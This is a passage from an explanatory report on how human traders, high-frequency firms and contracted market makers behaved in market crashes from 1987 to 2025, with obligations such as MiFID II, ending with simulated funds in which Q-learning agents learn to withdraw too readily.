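A trade of $100,000 therefore cost $30 more than before, and a trade of $10 million cost about $1,500 less. The two effects cancel out for a trade of about $2.1 million. The 7% of large trades above that size made up 45% of the total volume. The part of the cost that grows with size fell most, by 27.5%, for investors whose earlier trades had correctly anticipated prices. Cheap, rapid messages thus seem to have helped small traders at the expense of large, well-informed ones. The experiment does not show what the same fee would do in a crisis.

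### Cause, and the traders on the other side

Except for the fee change, these studies describe behaviour without showing what caused it. Brogaard and colleagues found that an extreme price movement was very slightly less likely in the ten seconds after high-frequency traders had been trading in the direction of the price. Desagre and colleagues found that high-frequency trading in the preceding interval was by far the strongest predictor of a very short crash. This does not prove that the traders caused the crashes, because news or a large order could attract fast traders and also move the price.

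The sample also leaves out any fall that a high-frequency trader stopped early by buying, because that fall never became extreme. It could therefore make these traders look less useful than they are. Trade records omit firms that have switched off, so the totals could have looked the same if 20 of the 26 Nasdaq firms had quit and the other six had traded more. And since Nasdaq handled only 30% to 40% of trading in these stocks, a firm could have bought there while selling elsewhere, although Brogaard and colleagues think this unlikely.

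When several stocks moved and high-frequency traders added 549 shares of pressure in each, slower traders took the other side of those trades. In these records, they most closely resemble the anchoring traders who kept Novotny's simulated market going. The records do not show whether they would have bought more or less without the machines, or at what price. Nawn and Banerjee suggest that slower traders in India may have pulled back because they feared losing to faster ones. If so, removing the machines would have brought back some of the human supply, and counting the machines' orders overstates what the machines add.

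The records from Toronto, Nasdaq, Sweden, Canada and India all date from 2006 to 2013. In the Nasdaq study, Sokolov and colleagues warned that high-frequency trading might change enough to make their results out of date.

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst days. If high-frequency traders had sold an extra 10,000 shares in each of 45 of the Nasdaq movements, about one in a thousand, the average of 243 shares absorbed would have dropped by only 10. Within the sample, size alone did not make these traders withdraw. They absorbed an average of 546 shares in the largest quarter of movements and 116 in the smallest. But even in that largest quarter, the average price change was only 0.65%. The crash of 6 May 2010 was many times larger and hit many stocks at once. When many stocks moved together, high-frequency traders had already switched to trading in the direction of the price change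 in much smaller movements.

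## Reconstructions of individual market breakdowns

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within a few more. Investigators later used the records of individual traders to reconstruct this crash and a similar episode in US government bonds in 2014. They could see who had stopped trading, and for the 2010 crash they also asked the firms why.

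### The sell order of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, where nobody has a duty to quote prices. Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, SEC official Berman (2010) reported that standing orders to buy had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

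At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to FOW, the same fund manager had spent five hours on a sale at least as large within the previous year, carried out partly by hand.

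Tying sales to volume was dangerous because volume does not measure how much anyone wants to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same 10,000 contracts among themselves once more within that first minute, the volume doubles and the program sells 1,800, even though investors have bought no more than before.

High-frequency traders did pass contracts around in this way. They first bought about 3,300 more than they sold, then cut that position by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 while trading nearly 140,000 contracts. In 14 seconds just after 2:45 they traded another 27,000, about half the total volume, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell by 1.7% in those seconds, and standing orders to buy shrank to about 1,000 contracts.

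At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds to stop a cascade of further sales. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

The mutual fund, meanwhile, kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards. The price recovered even though the fund was selling more than twice as fast as before, because there were more buyers. This supports Duffy's view that the pause let liquidity return, although a single crash cannot show what would have happened without the pause.

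### Private pauses in the share market

A separate crisis in individual shares began as the futures were recovering. Traders who exploit price gaps between markets had been buying cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the selling pressure from futures to shares. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, told the US Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that 326 securities fell by more than 60%. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, nearly 70% of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves.

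SEC staff spent the summer interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and exchanges. Firms said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they were hitting limits on their holdings, losses and system capacity. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data were right. Berman recalled that the staff had expected to hear about exchanges' technical rules.

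Many of these exits began as safe stops, in the sense used in the opening section. At some firms the trading systems paused automatically, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. According to FOW, some firms feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some resumed with wider spreads or smaller orders, and others stayed out. A few switched to manual trading but could cover only a few securities, while the number of shares traded rose nearly tenfold.

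The opening section suggested asking whether money would have kept the agent working. On 6 May, buyers could have made a great deal of money. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Berman estimated that $25 million of buying at the 23% discount could have stopped the fall. But buying would be profitable only if the price was wrong, and firms that doubted their own data could not know that. A larger discount might not have helped much, because an even lower price would have looked even more like an error or a disaster.

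The exchanges' procedure for cancelling trades gave firms another reason to stay out of the market. Suppose a share cost $50 at 2:40, and a market maker bought it for $19 in the crash and resold it for $48 a few minutes later. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level, so they would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The firm would then have sold a share it did not own, and if it had to buy one for $50, it would have lost $2 instead of making $29. If it had originally bought the share for $21, both trades would have stood and it would have made $27. Firms could not have known during the crash which trades would be cancelled, because the exchanges chose the 60% threshold afterwards.

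The firms' pauses also started and ended at different times, so those still trading faced the selling alongside fewer and fewer others. The SEC responded by approving a common five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Usual behaviour in an unusual market

In *The Flash Crash*, the best-known study of the futures crash, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, by more than 15,000 accounts. They used the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. Both groups were free to leave the market at any time.

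They then measured how each group's holdings changed, second by second, as the price moved:

Δ*y*(*t*) = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*(*t* − 1) + *δy*(*t* − 1) + Σ *β*(*i*)Δ*p*(*t* − *i*) + error, for *i* from 0 to 20.

Here *y* is the number of contracts the group holds and *p* is the price. A negative *δ* means the group reduces its holdings. A positive *β*(0) means it buys in the same second as the price rises and sells in the same second as it falls. On the three ordinary days, *β*(0) was positive for High Frequency Traders, who traded with price moves, and negative for the slower Market Makers, who traded against them, as a textbook market maker does.

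The researchers then let all these numbers take different values during the crash. For High Frequency Traders, only one of the 21 price coefficients changed significantly while prices were falling, and a joint test found no significant change. The pattern did change for Market Makers. Some Market Maker accounts did not trade that day, and the regulators found that fewer were active during parts of the crash.

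On this evidence, High Frequency Traders kept trading. Their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two thirds more contracts than usual. But they never held enough contracts to absorb the selling. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for others to hold. High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 on any of the four days, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who could sell shares against the futures they bought, which is how the selling pressure reached the share market.

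Kirilenko and colleagues also looked at who traded just before the price changed. On the three ordinary days, High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of the purchases that filled existing sell offers at the best price, but 58% in the last 100 contracts before that price rose. They apparently took the last cheap offers before slower traders could withdraw them. The pattern was broadly the same on 6 May. A regulator who asked these firms to behave normally in a crisis would therefore be asking them to keep trading this way.

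The claim that their behaviour did not change also has limits. The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change. The data cover completed trades and leave out orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, so a firm could have halved the size of its standing offers without this showing up directly.

High Frequency Traders and Market Makers both built up holdings while prices were falling. High Frequency Traders then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, whereas Market Makers kept theirs until after the pause. This is the reversal described in the opening section, and any check on whether the selling firms were present would have missed it. Berman found a similar shift in shares, where a group of 17 high-frequency firms went from roughly neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, in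 line with the market as a whole. Their activity then dropped considerably, just as the crisis in individual shares began.

### 15 October 2014 in US government bonds

Treasury securities are the bonds that the US government sells to borrow money, and a bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. When the price rises, the yield falls. Just after 9:33 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, equivalent to a price rise of roughly 1.4%. In the next five minutes it climbed back to 1.99%. No news explained either move. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but yields had already moved 0.11 percentage points in response, when past experience suggested about 0.02.

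Five official bodies, among them the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015), investigated the episode and published their findings in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*. They had records of orders as well as trades, so they could see what each type of firm was offering even when nobody accepted. They compared two main groups. Principal trading firms trade their own money almost entirely by computer, and many are high-frequency traders. Bank dealers also serve customers and do more of their trading by hand.

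| In the market for the bonds themselves | Principal trading firms | Bank dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten-year trading as prices rose | 73.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of ten-year trading as prices fell back | 62.3% | 33.6% |
| Share of depth at the three best prices as prices rose | 80% | less than 15% |
| Share of depth at the three best prices as prices fell back | about 65% | about 30% |
| Change in quantities offered | large cut on both sides | few or no offers to sell at times |
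| Change in spread | stayed narrow | much wider |

The banks came closer than the automated firms to withdrawing from the market, which is what automated firms are usually accused of doing in a crisis. For short periods, a buyer would have found almost no bank willing to sell in this market, while the automated firms kept offering both to buy and to sell. In the related futures market, the average spread that day was 1.2 price steps, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. Trading never stopped, the price passed through every level on its way up and down, and nobody had to cancel a trade.

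But the automated firms had also cut back heavily. Depth in the ten-year bond was about a fifth of its average for the year, and they supplied 80% of that, or about 16% of the average. These firms normally supply most of the depth, so they accounted for most of its fall and had probably cut their own offers by two thirds or more. Anyone trading $100 million of the bonds, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best ones on display.

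Smaller offers at an unchanged price, as in the previous section, hurt only people with a lot to trade. Wider spreads also hurt small traders, because a market maker that still offers to buy 300 shares but lowers its price from $10.00 to $9.90 pays every seller ten cents less a share. With the banks' method, a customer at least knows in advance what a large trade will cost.

The investigators also found that the automated firms' programs affected the market in different ways. Some kept making markets and probably helped to prevent sudden jumps in price. Others bought aggressively as the price rose and sold as it fell. A market maker that has sold too many bonds may have to buy some back quickly, but most of these purchases were not of that kind, because they increased positions the programs already held. The two kinds of trading nearly cancelled out, so the automated firms as a group ended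 with about the same holdings as before. A study that looked only at net trading, as several in the previous section did, would have detected almost none of this activity.

Futures traders could see only the ten nearest prices on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the rising price brought several large offers to sell into view, and the price began to fall without anyone having to return to the market. Most of those offers never traded. The banks' share of trading and of order-book depth then rose, which suggests that they returned once prices were falling.

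The automated firms look better in this comparison, but it does not directly compare machines with people, because banks use trading programs too, and some participants of unstated type switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by telephone. The records also leave out trades between banks and their own customers. A bank that left the electronic market may still have been finding bonds for its clients, a service the automated firms seldom offer.

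### 10 October 2025 in cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrency exchanges handle a shortage of buyers differently, and their method can make staying in the market riskier. On 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of traders' positions as prices fell.

Most of this trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no end date. Suppose Ana deposits $10 to bet that a coin priced at $100 will rise. A market maker takes the other side and gains whatever Ana loses. At $90, Ana's deposit is gone and the exchange tries to sell her position. If nobody buys until the price reaches $80, somebody has to cover the other $10 of her loss. Exchanges keep an insurance fund for this. When the fund is too small, an exchange can close the market maker's winning position at $90, a step called auto-deleveraging. The market maker then gains $10 instead of $20.

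A trader who was only betting on a fall loses half the winnings. A market maker may lose much more, because it usually also holds the coin, perhaps on another exchange, to balance the bet. Before the forced closure, its $20 loss on the coin and $20 gain on the contract cancelled out. Afterwards it is down $10 and still owns a falling coin, with nothing to offset the next drop. It can sell the coin, which pushes the price down further, or try to hedge again in a market with few buyers. It also has to expect that the exchange may forcibly close any new position.

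The market maker Wintermute has said that its own rules made it stop trading during the crash. A reasonable rule against holding unprotected positions would have that effect. In the crash, as with the cancelled share trades of 2010, an exchange's emergency procedure could remove one half of a balanced pair of trades and leave the firm with the other, so a careful firm that knows this will leave the market earlier.

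Wintermute's explanation is still a firm's own account of its absence, and any firm would rather attribute an exit to prudence than to the pursuit of profit. The same is true of what firms told the SEC in 2010, although investigators could compare those interviews with order records. The records can show when a firm left, but it is harder for outsiders to establish whether the firm chose its limits to protect itself from ruin or to avoid a few unprofitable hours.

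### April 2025, when trading continued

The tariff turmoil of April 2025 is a useful comparison because the main American markets kept working even though liquidity became very poor. Treasury securities became harder to trade, but trading continued without the large-scale Federal Reserve purchases that were needed to restore the market in March 2020.

The 90% loss of depth that Global Trading reported in S&P 500 futures in April 2025 was near the current price. Berman found that before the 2010 crash, depth within about 0.1% of the E-mini's price was stable all morning and for most of the afternoon, while orders further from the price were disappearing from the book. Depth near the price would therefore have given more cause for concern in April 2025 than in the hours before the 2010 crash.

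One possible reason for the difference is that in April 2025 everybody knew why prices were moving. A firm that sees prices collapse after a tariff announcement may dislike the risk, but it has no reason to think its data feed is broken. On 6 May 2010 and 15 October 2014, traders could find no news to match the price moves. The Treasury investigators noted that the ten-year yield had moved over a wider range than on that October day only three times since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement. If this is right, safe stops that respond to confusion are most likely to coincide when a move has no visible cause. A handful of events cannot confirm this explanation, and the April 2025 selling was also spread over days, which gave people time to step in.

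### Disputed causes

Even with records of every trade, investigators have not agreed on what caused the crash of 2010. The two American regulators said it began with the mutual fund's sell order. Kirilenko and colleagues list several other accounts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that traded immediately against standing bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, however, found that half of the fund's orders were instructions to sell at whatever price was available. They also argued that the normal link between the futures and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down. If so, the missing buyers were the traders who connect the two markets, and requiring market makers to keep quoting would not have replaced them.

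In a 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response. The published version reports the same sales by these traders before the pause and says that the sales coincided with further price falls, but it explicitly avoids inferring cause from its comparison of holdings and prices. Holdings and prices affect each other within the same second, and no record of trades can fully separate the two effects.

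Investigators found no single cause for the breakdown of 15 October 2014. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partners also collected the same records for 16 other days, four of them volatile, which partly remedies the problem of studying only the days that went wrong. Trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller were more common in the volatile minutes of 15 October, but they also occurred on other days, and the investigators could not say whether they played any part. Automated firms' share of the day's trading was about the same as on other days when the market worked normally, so their presence cannot by itself explain the breakdown.

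## Comparisons with human traders and with traders under contract to stay

Records of what machines did in a falling market do not show whether people would have done better. Human traders did badly in the crash of October 1987. *Liquidity Provision Under Stress* (Raman, Robe and Yadav, 2016) says that floor traders in New York and dealers on Nasdaq "both closed shop" in the crash, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October. The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, found that some specialists bought heavily as prices fell while others sold. The specialists had a duty to keep trading, but some ran out of money to do it.

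There were no high-frequency market makers in 1987 to compare them with, so a fair test has to come from a later market.

### Pit traders and machines in the oil market

Raman and colleagues studied crude oil futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange, where market makers have never had a duty to quote. Until September 2006, daytime traders dealt face to face in a trading pit. The exchange then opened electronic trading during the same hours, and by spring 2007 most of the business had moved to it. The researchers used confidential records to follow individual accounts through the change.

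An account counted as a fast machine if it traded more than about 2,000 times a day and held almost nothing overnight. Sixteen accounts qualified between October 2006 and March 2007. The human market makers in the study traded fewer than 450 times a day, in the pit or on screens. The market counted as stressed if, over the past hour, either volatility or the imbalance between customers' buying and selling had been more than two standard deviations above its average.

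| Group | Usual share of trading | Change when volatility was high | Change when customers' orders were one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machines, October 2006 to March 2007 | 29% of electronic trading | down 4.3 points | down 0.8 points |
| Pit traders, same months | 81% of pit trading | no measurable change | no measurable change |
| Pit traders, January to June 2006 | 84% of pit trading | no measurable change | down 6.0 points |

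High volatility reduced the machines' share of trading but not people's. The machines' decline shrank to 2.8 points once the researchers allowed for trading in the preceding minutes and other conditions. People trading on screens slightly increased their share, so the pit traders probably did not stay just because they could see whom they were dealing with. Raman and colleagues think the machines and people differed because fast machines make money by reading the flow of orders quickly, which is little help when the price depends on news about oil.

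A shortage of oil storage allowed a second test. Sellers of these futures deliver the oil to Cushing, Oklahoma, and from mid-December 2008 to mid-February 2009 the price depended heavily on how full the tanks there were, which the public learned only once a week. During this period, the machines' share of trading fell by 2.6 percentage points from about 58%, while the share traded by people on screens rose by about 1.7 points from about 13%. The failure of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was a much bigger shock but less specific to oil, and the machines' share did not measurably change after it.

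People were not more reliable in every respect. When customers all wanted to trade the same way, the pit traders' share fell more in early 2006 than the machines' share did later, although a simpler comparison in the same study found no drop. The machines' smaller share in volatile periods also did not necessarily mean that they traded less. Those periods were busier than usual, and by a rough calculation from the study's averages, the machines traded nearly as many contracts a minute as before.

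The pit traders also charged more. The average spread was 0.38% of the price in the pit in early 2006 and 0.04% on screens a few months later. A market maker that earns more from ordinary customers can afford to lose more to informed ones, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. The pit traders may therefore have stayed because they earned more by staying, and a machine with the same income might have stayed too. The study's periods of high volatility were also far too common to count as crashes, since they made up about 3% of the minutes on screens.

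### Two exchange outages in July 2015

A technical fault can show what a group of traders contributes, because it removes them for reasons unrelated to the market. In one week of July 2015, separate faults stopped trading on two American exchanges while all the others stayed open. One of the two, the NYSE, had designated market makers, and the other had only voluntary ones. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) found that liquidity did not change when the voluntary market makers disappeared, but fell across the whole market, including on exchanges that were still working, when the designated ones did.

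The NYSE halted trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes on 8 July. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) compares NYSE-listed shares with Nasdaq-listed shares in the 19 minutes around the start of the halt.

| | NYSE-listed shares | Nasdaq-listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread before | 0.183% | 1.17% |
| Average spread after | 0.269% | 1.19% |
| Change in spread | up 47% | up 1.7% |
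| Change in depth at the best prices | down 20% | down 3% |

At these spreads, someone who bought $10,000 of NYSE-listed shares and immediately sold them would have paid about $27 instead of $18. Total trading volume was normal because trading moved to other exchanges. In small companies' shares, spreads rose by 51%, but depth did not fall and later increased. In large companies' shares, spreads soon returned to about their earlier level, but depth stayed low. The SEC found that the NYSE was more often the only exchange offering the best price in thinly traded shares, so when it closed, the next-best price was further away.

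The NYSE normally matched the best available price for about 70% of the day, more than any other exchange, so closing it removed much more than its designated market makers. The other outage helps isolate their effect only if the two exchanges were otherwise about equally important. The experiment also measures what designated market makers contribute while they are working, so it cannot show whether they would stay through a crash.

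Other studies also find that contracts help on ordinary days. The NYSE gives designated market makers stronger duties and incentives in stocks that trade fewer than a million shares a day. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2018) compared the same companies just above and below that threshold and found more depth and narrower spreads below it. In Chile, spreads fell as a result of tax benefits for companies that hired designated market makers. *Tax Incentives for Designated Market Makers* (van Kervel, Larraín and Sabat, 2025) attributes about half of that fall to the market makers' obligations.

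### The empty trading floor of March 2020

On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 but continued electronic trading. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared changes in NYSE shares with changes in similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. They found that the closure widened spreads and increased pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a share's price from its estimated value. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

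The effects were strongest around each day's opening and closing auctions, according to passages from an earlier draft in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. The researchers think this is because supplying liquidity is least routine at those times. They also concluded from two partial reopenings of the floor that meeting in person helps traders pass on useful information.

In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) found that the closing auction improved during the same closure. Before each auction, the exchange publishes an estimate of the closing price. While the floor was shut, the gap between the estimate five minutes before the close and the final price shrank by 31% relative to Nasdaq. The gain disappeared when the floor reopened on 26 May.

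The reason was that floor brokers, who handle orders for clients, had the privilege of adding or cancelling orders until seconds before the auction, while almost everyone else had to commit ten minutes before it. Closing the floor removed both the brokers' skill and their ability to surprise other traders. Hu and Murphy suggest that the two studies may be compatible if the privilege partly subsidises firms that both trade on the floor and have a duty to keep spreads narrow during the day. Other investors in the closing auction would then be paying part of those firms' compensation for staying.

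The closure is more relevant than the outages of 2015 because it happened during a real crisis. But it tested people working alongside machines, and a gain from having both does not show that people alone would have coped better.

The exchanges disagree about how well contracted market makers do under stress. The NYSE says that on volatile days spreads widen by 0.54 percentage points for its own listed shares, compared with 0.77 for Nasdaq-listed shares. *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020), written by Nasdaq's chief economist, disputes that contracted market makers do any better. Both exchanges have a commercial interest in the answer. The NYSE's comparison is also weak because Nasdaq lists many more small companies, whose spreads are wide even on calm days.

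### Contracted market makers in Paris

The best evidence on contracted market makers in falling markets comes from Paris. In *Do Designated Market Makers Provide Liquidity During Downward Extreme Price Movements?*, Bellia and colleagues studied every order in 37 large French stocks during 2013. Traders had to mark the orders they sent under a market-making contract, and the French regulator had identified which traders were high-frequency. All the contracted market makers were high-frequency traders, some at specialist trading firms and others at investment banks.

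The researchers looked for sustained falls, where Brogaard and colleagues' study of Nasdaq had picked out large ten-second changes. Every second, they calculated

*T* = √(*h*/*k*) × *trend*/*volatility*,

where *h* is the length of the period used for the estimates and *k* is a constant. In a normal market, *T* is between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A fall counted as extreme when *T* dropped below about −4.9, which means that the price was moving in one direction much faster than its usual ups and downs would explain.

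For example, shares in the engineering company Technip fell by 2.35% in 15 minutes on 25 June 2013, but most of the ten-second changes during that fall were ordinary for the day. The largest ten-second drop came about an hour earlier, when the price had no overall trend. Only about a quarter of the extreme falls in Paris would have counted under the main Nasdaq method. The new measure is closer to what hurts a market maker in Aldridge's model, which is a long run of losses in the same direction.

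The researchers found 148 such falls, with an average drop of 1.35% in 9.5 minutes. They called 121 of them isolated, because no more than four stocks fell together. The other 27 were market-wide.

| Group | Isolated falls | Market-wide falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-owned contracted market makers | bought throughout | sold in the last third |
| Contracted market makers at specialist firms | little net trading | sold in the middle third |
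| Banks' fast trading for their own accounts | sold early | sold in the first two thirds |
| Slower traders | no clear direction | bought throughout |

Bank-owned market makers thus did their job when a single stock fell, but when many fell at once they sold, partly by accepting other traders' standing offers to buy, which used up liquidity. Their duty did not remove the pattern that the Nasdaq study had found in high-frequency traders generally. According to Bellia and colleagues, Anand and Venkataraman reached a more favourable conclusion about Toronto, where contracted market makers helped limit the damage when voluntary ones withdrew together.

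Slower traders mattered more than the contracts. When selling was just as heavy but no extreme fall followed, slower traders bought much more, while the contracted market makers often still sold. But slower traders have no obligation to stay in the market, and the price fell sharply when they committed too little money.

All 27 market-wide falls happened on two days. On 17 April, 14 stocks fell after the French government cut its growth forecast and announced new austerity measures. On 3 September, 13 stocks fell without any significant news that the researchers could find. Stocks that fall together are not independent evidence, so the result for market-wide falls rests on closer to two observations than 27. The result is more credible because it agrees with the much larger Nasdaq sample.

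### Why the contract did not hold them

For most of the year, the market makers' rebate for supplying liquidity was at most 20 euros for every million euros traded. Bellia and colleagues estimate that bank-owned market makers earned about 25 euros from it per fall, and those at specialist firms about 30. Even if they had bought in every trade, they would have earned only about 160 euros.

In isolated falls, the bank-owned market makers lost an average of 2,800 euros as a group. In market-wide falls, when they switched to selling, their average loss was 76 euros, too small to distinguish from zero. The rebate would have to be about 110 times larger, or 0.22% of the sum traded, to cover the loss in an isolated fall on its own.

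The traders under contract could still afford to stay. The 121 isolated falls cost them about 340,000 euros over the year, while their market making in these stocks earned about 4.9 million euros after fees. The contract also brought other benefits, including lower fees for accepting other traders' offers, discounts on data and computer space at the exchange, and a way to avoid a French tax on high-frequency trading. A firm would have lost these benefits if it lost its contract, but it could leave during a fall and still keep the contract.

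The contract required a firm to quote both buying and selling prices for 95% of the trading session. Trading in Paris lasted eight and a half hours, so a firm could be absent for about 25 minutes a day, more than twice the length of the average extreme fall. While present, it could quote at almost any distance from the best price. In early 2013 it had to match the best price in each stock only 10% of the time, a target it could easily meet on calm afternoons. From June, the exchange averaged this figure over a month.

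The minimum size at the best price was 5,000 euros. These terms allowed a firm to offer to buy 5,000 euros of shares while selling 500,000 euros' worth to other buyers. These exits were a choice by the test from the opening section, since more money or a stricter contract would probably have kept the firms buying.

The exchange revised the contract in June 2013, partly by requiring firms to supply a minimum share of each month's trading. Such changes can improve trading on ordinary days. *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers*, another study of the Paris market, found that changes in contract design narrowed spreads, especially in stocks where competition between contracted market makers increased most. But a monthly target gives no extra weight to the few minutes when other traders most need a buyer.

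### European rules and their exemptions

MiFID II, a European Union law on financial markets, has made such contracts compulsory for many firms since January 2018. A firm whose algorithms regularly quote both buying and selling prices on an exchange must sign a market-making agreement with that exchange. The detailed rules require the firm to quote for at least half of each day's trading hours, at competitive prices and with similar amounts on both sides.

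The rules let firms stop in exceptional circumstances. These include volatility so extreme that it pauses trading in most instruments in a market segment, war, strikes, civil unrest, cyber sabotage, and a breakdown of orderly trading on the exchange. A firm may also stop if it cannot manage its own risks prudently, for example because its data feed has failed or it has problems with capital or margin. The exchange must publicly announce all of these circumstances except the last.

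An exemption for a failed data feed is sensible because it lets a trader stop safely. The exemption for capital and margin is harder to design. In the spirals that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe, falling prices cause margin problems at many firms at once, so the exemption could excuse most of them in the same hour, each for a genuine reason, and leave the market without buyers.

The exemption for extreme volatility would have made no difference in the 148 Paris falls, because none triggered a trading pause. The ordinary allowance matters more, because a firm that has to quote for half of an eight-and-a-half-hour day can be absent for more than four hours without breaking the rule. For shares and some other widely traded instruments, the European rules also require exchanges to offer incentives for quoting in stressed markets. The 2013 contract had no such incentives. How much they help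 depends on whether they are closer to 25 euros or to 2,800.

### What a binding duty would have to specify and pay for

A duty meant for crises has to apply to particular moments. An exchange could define stress in advance, for instance by a measure like *T* or by the number of stocks falling together. It could then check each firm's quotes during stressed minutes separately from the firm's monthly average. Grid operators similarly require power equipment to stay connected through a specified disturbance.

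The duty also needs to set a maximum distance from the latest price and a minimum amount, and to require new quotes after each trade. Otherwise a firm can comply with stub quotes or with an offer to buy 5,000 euros of shares. The duty must also limit net selling during the fall, because the Paris market makers did most harm by selling. But a market maker that has just bought more than it can safely hold must be able to sell some of it. If an exchange forbids this, firms will buy less in the first place.

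Any list of permitted exits should state the fault, how the firm proves it and when the firm must return. The duty should also end once the firm has bought or lost a stated amount. A trading pause or a backstop then has to take over, because a market maker with unlimited obligations would eventually go bankrupt and leave anyway.

Payment for staying in the market has to cover rare, large losses as well as frequent small ones. Compensating the bank-owned market makers in Paris for every isolated fall in 2013 would have cost about 340,000 euros. But if they had agreed to buy a million euros of each of the 37 stocks in a crash, and prices had fallen another 10% before they could sell, they would have lost 3.7 million euros, about three quarters of a year's profit. A yearly fee for accepting this risk would work like an insurance premium, and would have to be higher the more often the market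 makers expected such a crash.

The firm must also have the money when the crash comes. The specialists of 1987 had earned income from their role for years, but some still ran out of money in a day. Paying the firm a fee does not prevent this if its owners can withdraw the fee as profit every year, so the contract has to require the firm to keep enough cash or secure credit to make the largest purchase it has promised. That money earns little while it is held in reserve. Somebody has to cover the cost on every calm day, through exchange fees, payments from listed companies, or the wider spreads that customers once paid in the oil pit.

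## Simulated markets with AI agents

The trading programs in the records described so far mostly followed rules that programmers had written. AI agents learn a rule from experience or work out each decision from a written prompt, so their behavior in a falling market is harder to predict. Danielsson and Uthemann expect them to act alike in a crisis, but a theoretical model cannot show that they will. Researchers can put different AI agents through the same shock in a simulated market and compare the results.

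### Learning to leave a sound fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same decision to trial-and-error learners and to language models. Thirty investors in a fund choose at the same time whether to take out $1 each or stay, while another 20 never leave. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, so every exit costs the investors who stay. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2*θ* dollars, where *θ* measures the fund's health on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other 29 all leave, staying pays only 1.31*θ* dollars. Whatever the others do, an investor should leave when *θ* is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.76. Between those values, the best choice depends on how many others leave.

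The trial-and-error learners used a standard method called Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate of what staying pays and another of what leaving pays. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random in order to explore. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

When the fund always paid what it owed, these learners all left if *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. The researchers then made *θ* the probability that the fund would pay anything at all. This didn't change the average payoff, so the decision should have stayed the same. But the learners now left whenever *θ* was below about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

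Suppose *θ* is 0.8. If nobody else leaves, staying pays $2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.60, while leaving pays a certain $1. If the learner has correctly estimated the value of staying at $1.60, five defaults in a row reduce that estimate to about 94 cents, and it starts to leave. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. After that, the learner finds out what staying pays only when it picks at random, which it does less than 1% of the time by the end of training. If the other learners have also left, staying pays an average of only $1.05, so even an accurate estimate would barely favour staying.

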